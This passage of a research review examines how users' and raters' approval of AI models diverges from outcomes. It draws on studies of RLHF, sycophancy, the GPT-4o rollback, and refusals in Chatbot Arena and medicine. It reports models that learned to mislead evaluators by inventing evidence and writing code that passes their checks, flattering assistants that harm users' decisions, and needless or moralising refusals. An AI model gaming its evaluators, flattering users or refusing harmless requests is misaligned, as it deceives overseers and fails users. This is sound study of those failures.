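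### When training makes the rater's job harder

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training an assistant can also make people worse at judging it. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, so they had no reason to favour a pleasing answer.

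One version of the question-answering model used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. A second version used judgments from people who had checked answers to similar questions without a time limit. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which stood in for the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

| Training signal | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
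|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering models had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

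When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The study used small models and tested whether single outputs were correct, not which of two was better. Its programming case still resembles a delayed harm, because a program that passes a quick check can fail months later on an unusual input. It also suggests that w, the weight a rater gives to what is not yet visible, can fall during training.

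### What users reward in real conversations

In their ratings, users favour some conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. It used an AI classifier to identify conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Examples from the study's wider analysis include telling a user that ordinary coincidences prove surveillance, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing a romantic message for the user to send word for word.

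Approval of such conversations was above average for all three kinds of distortion and across subject areas, so this was not merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than help with code.

When the conversation contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, approval was still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but far below average if they had acted against their own values or accepted a value judgment that was not really theirs. Part of this gap comes from how the classifier recognised such cases. It often relied on users expressing regret about what they had done, for example "I regretted it instantly", and users who have just written that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

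Users who had come to believe something false usually had no such moment. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", because the false belief itself made the conversation seem valuable to them. Their ratings would not fall with time unless something exposed the mistake.

These figures show that users did not, on the whole, rate these conversations lower, but such ratings are far from a comparison between two responses. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it does not show which reply the user liked. Users saw no alternative, and they might have approved even more of a conversation that was equally warm but more careful. People chose whether to leave a rating, and those who did may differ from other users. A conversation with potential for distortion also did not necessarily cause harm.

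### A reward model that made little difference

The same study contains evidence against a strong version of the worry. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses would push an assistant towards this kind of behaviour. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited such behaviour, for example by asking what to do or presenting a doubtful claim for approval. They kept the 360 most likely to draw out a bad response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and another Claude model judged whether each response supported the distortion.

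Choosing the highest-scoring response from increasingly large sets, up to all 32, barely changed the share of such responses. Best-of-N selection gives roughly this result when a reward model has no consistent preference for or against them. Based on raw thumbs-up ratings, one would have expected a clear rise. Training the reward model for honesty and harmlessness may have offset the users' taste for validation, though the study did not test this.

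A flat average can also hide opposite preferences on different prompts, and the researchers say that the reward model did sometimes score the worse response higher. The AI judge was also inconsistent. It sometimes gave different verdicts on responses with no apparent difference, and sometimes judged identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best". The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult. Still, the result counts against the idea that any reward model built partly on human preferences must make an assistant more manipulative. It also suggests that ordinary training may not remove manipulative behaviour, because this reward model did not.

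### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how these signals can affect release decisions. OpenAI combined the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's flattery, and that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but it did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

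Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spent long periods talking to new models, said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable user data over these few testers' impressions.

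The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

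OpenAI's account does not establish that users approved at first and changed their minds later. The people who liked the model in the trial were a small sample, and the complaints came from a much larger public, so nobody knows whether the same individuals did both. Many people also recognised the flattery within two days, so this fault was not especially slow to appear. The trial missed it because it tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, none of which measured whether the praise was deserved. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even if trial users prefer the new version.

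## Honest disagreement: users' ratings set against later effects

Experiments can link people's approval of an assistant to what happened to them afterwards, which the GPT-4o episode could not. Researchers can randomly assign people to a flattering or a franker assistant, collect their ratings, and measure how the conversation affected them. The experiments so far show fairly clearly that flattery can leave people worse off than a franker assistant would, often without lowering their ratings of the assistant. There is much weaker evidence that disagreement leaves people better off than a neutral answer or no answer.

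### Advice about a quarrel

The largest effects appeared when people asked about their quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, each participant imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, forum readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that agreed with either the poster or the forum, wrote a message to the other person, and answered questions as the poster.

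In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattery than after criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Quality of the response | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
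|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, adviser labelled human or AI | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to the flattering AI with similar questions. Three quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their message to the other person, compared with half of those who had read a flattering one.

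The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Yet participants frequently called the flattering AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a developer who asked raters to reward objectivity might still reward flattery.

The second experiment shows that ratings can differ without a significant difference in effect. Participants rated the same replies higher for quality and trust if they believed that a person had written them. But the authorship label made no significant difference to how far the replies changed their view of the dispute.

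These effects all appeared within minutes, and willingness to make amends is only an intention. Nobody checked whether the participants with real quarrels later apologised, or whether apologising helped.

### Harm from flattery or benefit from criticism

The experiments on quarrels compared flattery with disapproval. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes the hidden instructions for the live conversations. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so some people who had behaved well must have been told they were in the wrong, and for them a stronger wish to apologise is not an improvement. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because forum readers had already agreed on who was at fault.

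A second difficulty is that the live experiment measures the effects of flattery and criticism added together. People who talked to the critical chatbot rated themselves at about 4.2 out of 7 for being in the right, and people who talked to the flattering one at about 5.2. Flattery produced the whole gap if people who had talked to nobody would have said 4.2, but criticism produced it if they would have said 5.2.

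Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They had found that people often took neutral replies as support. This makes a neutral reply hard to write, but one is still needed.

If the harm comes from flattery, a developer only needs to stop the assistant from giving undeserved praise. But if disagreement has a benefit of its own, users of a neutral assistant still miss that benefit, and training the assistant on low ratings for frank responses teaches it to withhold disagreement.

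### Three weeks of conversations

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included the missing groups. They preregistered all five of their studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. In the longest, 1,364 US adults spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations each with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The neutral AI presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. The fourth group used no AI and only filled in surveys at the start and end.

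Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations where the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could do some damage. The topics included ending a friendship, refusing to help someone and neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than the other two AI groups did. They also felt better afterwards, felt more understood, and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their ratings did not shift against the sycophantic AI over the three weeks. They even came to feel more understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Their other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

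Meanwhile, the sycophantic group became less satisfied with their contact with real people than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. The effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would put the average person in the sycophantic group below roughly 58% of the neutral group. The measure was also exploratory and was not one of the study's four main outcomes.

The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of those four: how understood they felt by other people, how ready they were to accept that they might be wrong, and how likely they were to rate themselves above the average person. On the fourth, the sycophantic group's preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the AI was 0.37 points weaker. The groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, and the three AI styles did not differ in their effect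 on emotional well-being, which fits with other trials of AI advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than people who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so this does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that criticism accounted for a fair part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found.

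The three-week study included a challenging AI, a neutral one and a group with no AI, so it could have tested whether pushback helps, but its main results compare these groups only with the sycophantic group, not with each other. The challenging group felt less certain of their own views than the sycophantic group did, while the neutral group did not differ significantly from the sycophantic group. Less certainty could be an improvement for someone about to end a friendship over a misunderstanding, but the researchers did not assess whether anyone's certainty was justified. The main results therefore contain no evidence that three weeks of being challenged left people better off than neutral conversations or none. Even a comparison with the no-AI group would be hard to interpret, because people may benefit from describing a problem 12 times, whatever the reply.

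### What steady approval means

People rated each conversation right after having it, so three weeks of high ratings show repeated immediate approval. They don't show that people endorse sycophancy on reflection, because people weren't looking back and rating earlier conversations.

Participants also couldn't notice the main harm, a difference of 0.19 points in average satisfaction between two groups, because none of them could know how satisfied they would have been with a different chatbot. The ratings show that repeated use alone doesn't correct people's approval, but they don't establish what people would prefer if they knew about the effect, or therefore whether the neutral AI was undervalued in the sense used here.

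In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try each of the three styles for three turns, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance.

This is the closest of these experiments to a single-turn comparison. People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. People may therefore pick a different AI when asked which they would like to keep talking to than when asked which advised them best, even if they answer both questions at the same moment.

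### Tasks with a result that can be checked

A good outcome is hard to define for a quarrel, but it was easy to define for the debugging task in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. When a student was wrong about what was broken, the sycophantic chatbot tended to go along with the mistake and the corrective one tended to correct it.

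Students improved the program by an average of 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, where 0% is the program as they found it and 100% is the program with every error fixed. The 4.8% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. One student followed an irrelevant suggestion for several turns, trying to get the code to run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

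The students nevertheless found the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable, and some blamed their poor results on how they had phrased their questions. We would expect similar ratings in the simple model from earlier in this report if the later benefit had a weight of zero. Neither chatbot was more pleasant to use, so preferences between them would have split almost evenly, despite the 44-point gap in results.

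The students did rate the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas. They also felt that their programs had improved more with it, a difference that appeared when they were asked about the work but not when they were asked about the chatbot.

One student also gave an unusually clear example of an unfair rating. The student was sure that the model was not overfitting, or memorising its training examples, because it used only six features. The corrective chatbot rightly said that it was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and then rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

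This experiment is strong evidence that agreeing with a beginner's mistakes does harm compared with correcting them. It is weaker evidence about the effects of disagreement in ordinary use. No group worked without AI, so some students might have done as well alone. Results also varied widely between students. The corrective chatbot had unusual help from a second model, which had access to the solutions and identified the student's mistaken beliefs. An assistant with less reliable information will sometimes correct people who were right.

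### When frankness costs approval and gains nothing measurable

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini three sets of instructions and compared the resulting versions with the ordinary model. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was mildly agreeable, and one was strongly agreeable. All four scored 53 to 54% on a test of general knowledge, but they behaved very differently when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

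The researchers then ran two experiments with people. In one, 200 participants discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated the assistant. In the other, 198 participants drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the assistant's feedback. Another AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant had helped.

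| Version | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-focused version | Average gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. They also found the accuracy-focused version less respectful than each of the others and trusted it less than the ordinary model. The agreeable versions earned no more approval than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated opinions on more than 70% of test questions. People seem more ready to lower an assistant's rating for challenging them than to raise it for extra flattery.

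People who used the accuracy-focused version added about 15 words to their emails, compared with about nine with the ordinary model, but their emails were not measurably better. The version's apparent lead in the table disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts. Its estimated effect on the final score, compared with the ordinary model, was between −0.13 and +0.18 points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

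The ratings and the emails came from different people doing different tasks, and nobody asked the writers who received franker feedback whether they resented it. The lack of any gain from franker feedback therefore doesn't show that users were right to dislike the franker assistant. An email about headphones may also be too easy to reveal much, because most people can write one without a serious mistake, which leaves an honest critic little to correct.

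The policy discussions had no correct answer, so a change of mind could not be judged right or wrong. People changed their opinions at about the same rate with every version. They lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one. Losing confidence benefits only people who had been too confident.

### A comparison with no AI at all

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people make better decisions with an assistant than alone. In the study, 1,510 US adults each did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, investing money, and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after a short chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their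 leaning.

Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between the final answers of people who leaned towards a higher answer and those who leaned towards a lower one, from 1.03 standard deviations among people who decided alone to about 0.81. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected such an assistant to push people further in the direction they already favoured. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat than without one.

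With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of the points supported the user's leaning, and the gap between the two groups was almost the same as if they had decided alone. So on this measure, the extra flattery cancelled the moderating effect that the ordinary assistant would have had, but did not push people to extremes.

This time, ratings and outcomes both favoured the less sycophantic assistant. Participants rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that people always prefer the more flattering assistant.

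The type of task probably explains much of the contrast with the quarrels. Few people take pride in their estimate of a stranger's tax bill, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or ego is at stake. The lunch-box user resembles both groups in part, because her sales rate is a matter of fact but the plan is her own.

People made better decisions with the ordinary assistant than with no AI, but it is not clear that disagreement was the reason. The assistant raised points against people's leanings, but it also helped them understand the tasks, and the study did not include a version that argued with everyone. The results do show that an assistant can be pleasant, lean towards the user's side and still improve a decision, if it mentions enough of what the user has overlooked.

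### Tone

If a frank response gets a low rating because of its tone, the developer can fix the wording without changing the advice. Better wording will have a limited effect if people dislike the disagreement itself. Experiments need to vary tone and disagreement separately to show which one lowers the rating.

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each verdict in a neutral style and again in the manner of a close friend. The warm style made no significant difference to people's quality ratings, their belief that they were in the right, or their willingness to make amends. Warm wording therefore does not explain why people preferred the flattering replies. But a friendly "you were in the wrong" still condemns the user, and they did not test a tactful reply that first acknowledged why the user had been upset, then described how the other person saw things.

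The other experiments separate tone from content less well. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-focused version to remain respectful, but people still found it less respectful. The researchers say they cannot tell whether this was because it disagreed or because of how it did so. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their AIs the same instructions on tone, but then removed affirming phrases from one AI's replies to make it neutral, which could also have made it colder.

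More hopefully, the students repairing programs enjoyed the corrective chatbot as much as the sycophantic one. In an example from Bo and colleagues, it praises the student's idea before correcting it. Either this friendly manner or the impersonal subject could explain why correcting students lowered their approval so little. One student found a friendly tone encouraging, but another had come to distrust agreeable chatbots and said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude".

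### Expecting honesty to hurt

People may also overestimate how unpleasant honesty will be. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) randomly assigned people to be honest, to be kind or to pay attention to how they communicated, while others only imagined doing so. According to Chicago Booth, the honest group had to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. In further experiments, people answered difficult personal questions honestly in front of someone close to them, or gave that person negative feedback. People underestimated how pleasant honesty would be and how much closer it would bring them to others, according to the University of Chicago's *People can afford to be more honest than they think*.

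A rater who makes this mistake misjudges how the user will feel straight away, which is different from giving too little weight to the future. A rater reading the frank reply to the lunch-box user has to guess how much it will sting, and may guess too high. If so, the reply loses points for distress the user would not have felt.

But this cannot explain the low ratings from people who had just experienced disagreement themselves, such as the participants with real quarrels, because they were reporting a reaction rather than predicting one. The findings may also not apply well to chatbots. Levine and Cohen's participants were the ones being honest, often with people who knew them well and had reason to trust their motives. An assistant usually has no such history with the user.

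Honesty between people doesn't always help, either. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, cite research in which honest feedback at work strengthened relationships and helped people grow, especially when the speaker made it easier to accept. They add that needlessly hurtful honesty, such as telling someone that their cooking is bad, can damage a relationship. The lunch-box user can still change her plan if the assistant tells her that her sales estimate is about eight times too high. But if it tells her that the boxes are ugly after she has paid for the stock, she can do very little, and a low rating would be fair.

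## Declining a request: when a low rating is a mistake and when it is fair

An assistant that disagrees with a user still gives her an answer, but one that declines her request may give her nothing, so she probably won't rate it highly. Whether her low rating undervalues the refusal depends on who benefits from the refusal.

Turning down the three-day schedule for coming off an antidepressant benefits the user later, so a rater can undervalue it. Refusing to help someone read a partner's private messages benefits the partner instead. Suppose this refusal leaves the user 2 points worse off and the partner 5 points better off. A user who cares only about her own interests would rate the refusal 2 points below helping, so under the Bradley–Terry model she would choose it 12% of the time. A rater who counted both people equally would rate it 3 points above helping and choose it 95% of the time.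 This disagreement would remain a year later because it is about whose interests count.

Some refusals help nobody, and a low rating for them is fair. If a user asks for a cheat code for a single-player video game and the assistant replies that cheating is wrong, the user loses a few minutes and no other player is better off.

The same refusal can belong to different groups depending on who is asking. A psychiatrist who wants the three-day schedule as a bad example for a lecture gains nothing from a refusal. A rater has to guess the user's purpose unless the user explains it or the assistant asks.

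### How refusals fare in public votes

Refusals do very badly in side-by-side voting. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed almost 50,000 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them to find refusals in the rest. The classifier separated refusals on ethical grounds, such as safety or legality, from refusals for lack of ability or information, and matched the hand labels 88% of the time.

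| Response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Excluding ties, refusals on ethical grounds lost about six times for every win, which puts them roughly 1.9 points behind in the Bradley–Terry model. Sharma and colleagues found that agreeing with the user gave an advantage of at most about 0.24 points. The two figures come from different data, but they suggest that training on such votes would discourage refusals much more strongly than it would encourage flattery.

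Many of these low ratings were probably fair. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. They included requests for light-hearted jokes and help with cheating in video games. But the tool checks for categories of unsafe content such as violence and hate and could easily miss a request that would harm only the user, so the 70% is not an estimate of how many refusals were unwarranted.

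Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. When the prompt was flagged as seeking help with illegal activity, refusals won 15%, but they still lost more than twice as often as they won. This is not surprising, since the voters had made the requests themselves.

AI judges are more lenient towards ethical refusals than human voters are. When GPT-4o judged the same comparisons, it picked ethical refusals 31% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3 70B picked them 27% of the time. Both models penalised refusals for lack of ability more than ethical ones, after adjustment for features such as length, whereas human voters penalised the ethical ones more. The models may favour responses like their own, because their developers trained them to decline certain requests. They also had no more information than the voters about what happened afterwards,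 so their leniency doesn't show that they are more far-sighted. A developer who replaces human labels with AI labels may therefore get an assistant that refuses more often without getting one that refuses at the right times.

### Declining instead of guessing

An assistant that lacks an answer can protect the user by saying so. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people rate such refusals compared with false answers. They showed each of 599 US adults 18 questions on subjects including health, law and finance. The AI refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the answers it did give were true and half were false.

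People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 1.2 for unexplained refusals and roughly 3 for false answers. Yet people rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the true ones, so they had some idea that something was wrong. The refusals didn't make the AI seem more careful, because people who saw them rated its other answers no more accurate than people who saw none did.

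Training on these ratings would teach an assistant to answer when it should decline. Suppose a true answer is worth 2 points to the user, a false one -4, and a refusal 0. The assistant should answer only if it is more than two-thirds sure of being right. But if it is trained to maximise the satisfaction these participants reported, its best strategy is to answer even when it is certain to be wrong.

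The low ratings probably undervalue the refusals, though the experiment doesn't prove it. People rated each answer before being told which were false, and they had no reason to act on any of them. Someone about to take a medicine would presumably prefer a refusal to an answer they knew was false. The low ratings were partly fair, however, because a refusal could deprive someone of a true answer as well as save them from a false one. Every question had a known answer, and the AI gave it correctly to other participants.

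### Explanations and partial help

How an assistant declines strongly affects its rating. When Nahar and colleagues had the AI add a short reason, such as having found conflicting information, satisfaction with a refusal rose from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant. Explanations therefore seem to help more when an assistant rarely refuses. Pasch also found that ethical refusals won more votes both when they were longer and when they stayed closer to the user's request.

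In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. They gave 480 people requests that could be innocent or harmful and asked them to imagine having a particular motive. One request was for classic jokes, and the motive was either to use them in a light-hearted book or to rework them into something offensive.

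People liked full compliance best, even when their imagined motive was harmful. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave reasons or redirected the user fell between partial compliance and a flat refusal. The imagined motive made very little difference, although the researchers could not check how seriously people took their roles.

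Some of the approval for partial compliance may come from people not noticing that anything is missing, in which case a higher rating would not mean that the response served them better. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a reply in which the AI sounds cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never says it is refusing. For the antidepressant user, this might be a few general remarks about withdrawal and gradual dose reduction. She could mistake them for a complete answer and still stop in three days. An open refusal that also explains how prescribers reduce a dose avoids this problem, but it might score lower.

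Recent models often do offer an alternative when they refuse a request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which declined 77% of the time. Of those refusals, 39% included a safer alternative, but 70% gave ethical reasons, the kind that Arena voters had penalised most. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from over 90% in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% by early 2026.

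Li and colleagues found that in about 40% of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm, the model described what the user wanted as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. The assistant may be right to withhold the information and still deserve a low rating if it makes a distressed person feel ashamed. The study covered only the models' replies, so it could not show how users would have reacted.

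### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Developers have tried to stop users' annoyance from deciding everything by collecting two kinds of label. Anthropic's early preference data, for example, had one part in which raters chose the more helpful response and another in which they identified the more harmful one. A developer can train a separate model on each kind of label and combine their scores:

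score = h − λc

Here h is the predicted helpfulness of a response, c is its predicted harm, and λ is how heavily the developer counts harm. Suppose a refusal scores 0 on both. Helping to read the partner's messages has h = 2 and c = 5, so its score is 2 − 5λ, and the assistant will refuse if λ is above 0.4. Helping with the video-game cheat also has h = 2, but the harm model mistakenly predicts c = 1, so its score is 2 − λ, and the assistant will refuse if λ is above 2. At λ = 1 the assistant correctly refuses the first request and helps with the second, but at λ = 3 it refuses both.

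This deals with the conflict between users and third parties better than a longer horizon could, because the developer no longer relies on the user to represent the partner's interests. The developer still has to choose λ, and preference data cannot determine how much of one person's convenience to give up for another's safety.

Separate labels help less with delayed benefits. Suppose the three-day schedule also has h = 2, and the withdrawal symptoms would do 4 points of harm. A harm rater who recognises this will give it c = 4, and at λ = 1 the assistant will refuse. But a rater who gives the later symptoms only a quarter of their proper weight will give it c = 1, the same as the harmless cheat code, and the assistant will write the schedule. Harm labels, too, are judgments people make on reading a response, and they can have their own biases, as Ghafouri and colleagues found.

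Harm labels also don't show whether a refusal is useful. "I can't help with that" is as harmless as a refusal that explains the danger and suggests seeing the prescriber, so raters have to rate the more useful refusal higher for helpfulness.

Reward models vary widely in how they rank refusals and compliance. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge. They often ranked partial compliance lowest, and several preferred a flat refusal if the user's stated motive was harmful. For requests that sounded harmful, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. So knowing only that an assistant is trained with a reward model gives little indication of whether it will learn to refuse too much or too little.

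### Doctors who say no

Doctors have long faced the same conflict when patients ask for antibiotics to treat a cough or cold. The drugs don't help in most cases, because the cause is a virus. Declining to prescribe them spares the patient side effects and also protects other people, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. A patient who fully considered their own future would value avoiding the side effects but might still ignore the benefit to others.

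*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined 47,695 rated video appointments for colds and bronchitis in the United States, excluding patients with other conditions that might have justified antibiotics. Patients gave five stars to 97.7% of appointments that ended with an antibiotic, 95.6% of those that ended with another prescription, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray, and 92.4% of those that ended with no prescription. One-star ratings were rare, but more common with no prescription (2.4%) than with an antibiotic (0.1%).

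The differences are small, and they may partly reflect other differences between patients, since doctors decided who got antibiotics. But even small differences can affect behaviour if doctors worry about their ratings, and doctors named this worry as one reason for overprescribing in surveys that Kambam and colleagues cite.

The telemedicine results are also fairly encouraging. All the doctors had received training in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. Their prescribing rates were far below published rates for telemedicine, almost 75% lower for colds, and more than 95% of their appointments still earned five stars. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show that the training caused these results. The review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* found that patients were less satisfied at practices that prescribed few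 antibiotics, but more satisfied when they received information and reassurance.

A study of adults with coughs in several countries, *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, found that going without antibiotics lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for them. People who ask an assistant for something nearly always hope to get it, so when it declines, they may react more like the disappointed patients than like the average patient.

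None of these ratings shows whether satisfied patients did better in the long run. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) looked for a link between satisfaction and later outcomes in survey data on 51,946 US adults. The study measured satisfaction in one year and medical care in the next, then tracked deaths over an average of 3.9 years, according to Cardiology Today (2012). The most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and 9% higher medical spending than the least satisfied quarter, The Hospitalist reported.

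The most satisfied patients also had 26% higher mortality. Brenda Sirovich, a doctor whose response to the study appears in the web post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, was troubled by the size of this figure because it far exceeded the increase in admissions. Sicker people may see their doctors more often and come to value them more, which would link satisfaction with death even if pleasing patients did no harm. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health, insurance and existing illnesses, but could not adjust for differences the survey missed. Other studies have linked higher satisfaction with lower mortality in hospital. Fenton's study also did not record whether doctors had refused any requests, so it is weak evidence that refusals save lives.

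The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people rate a refusal more highly if it comes with an explanation or some other help. The medical case for refusing carries over less easily. A doctor who withholds antibiotics for a cold can rely on a diagnosis and long experience with the drugs, whereas an assistant often has only one message from a stranger. A user can also put the same request to another model, while a patient needs a prescription. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated from Arena votes that strict refusal policies at the leading companies help lower-quality open models compete for risky requests.

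A refusal protects the antidepressant user only if she doesn't get the schedule elsewhere. None of these AI studies followed people after an assistant declined, so they don't show how many gave up, asked another model or saw a doctor. Without that information, nobody can say how often a low rating for a refusal is a mistake.

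## Teaching and feedback research: when ratings and learning part ways

Researchers seldom find out what happened to users after an assistant declined their requests, but they can easily test students. Teaching is therefore the best-studied case in which immediate approval can be compared with a measured outcome. It is also directly relevant to assistants that let learners struggle, because a teacher who makes students attempt a problem before explaining it likewise asks them to accept difficulty now so that they learn more in the end.

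### A harder class that taught more

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures with active classes covering the same physics at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided 149 students in introductory courses into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group had a lecture and the other had an active class. In the second, on fluids, the groups swapped methods.

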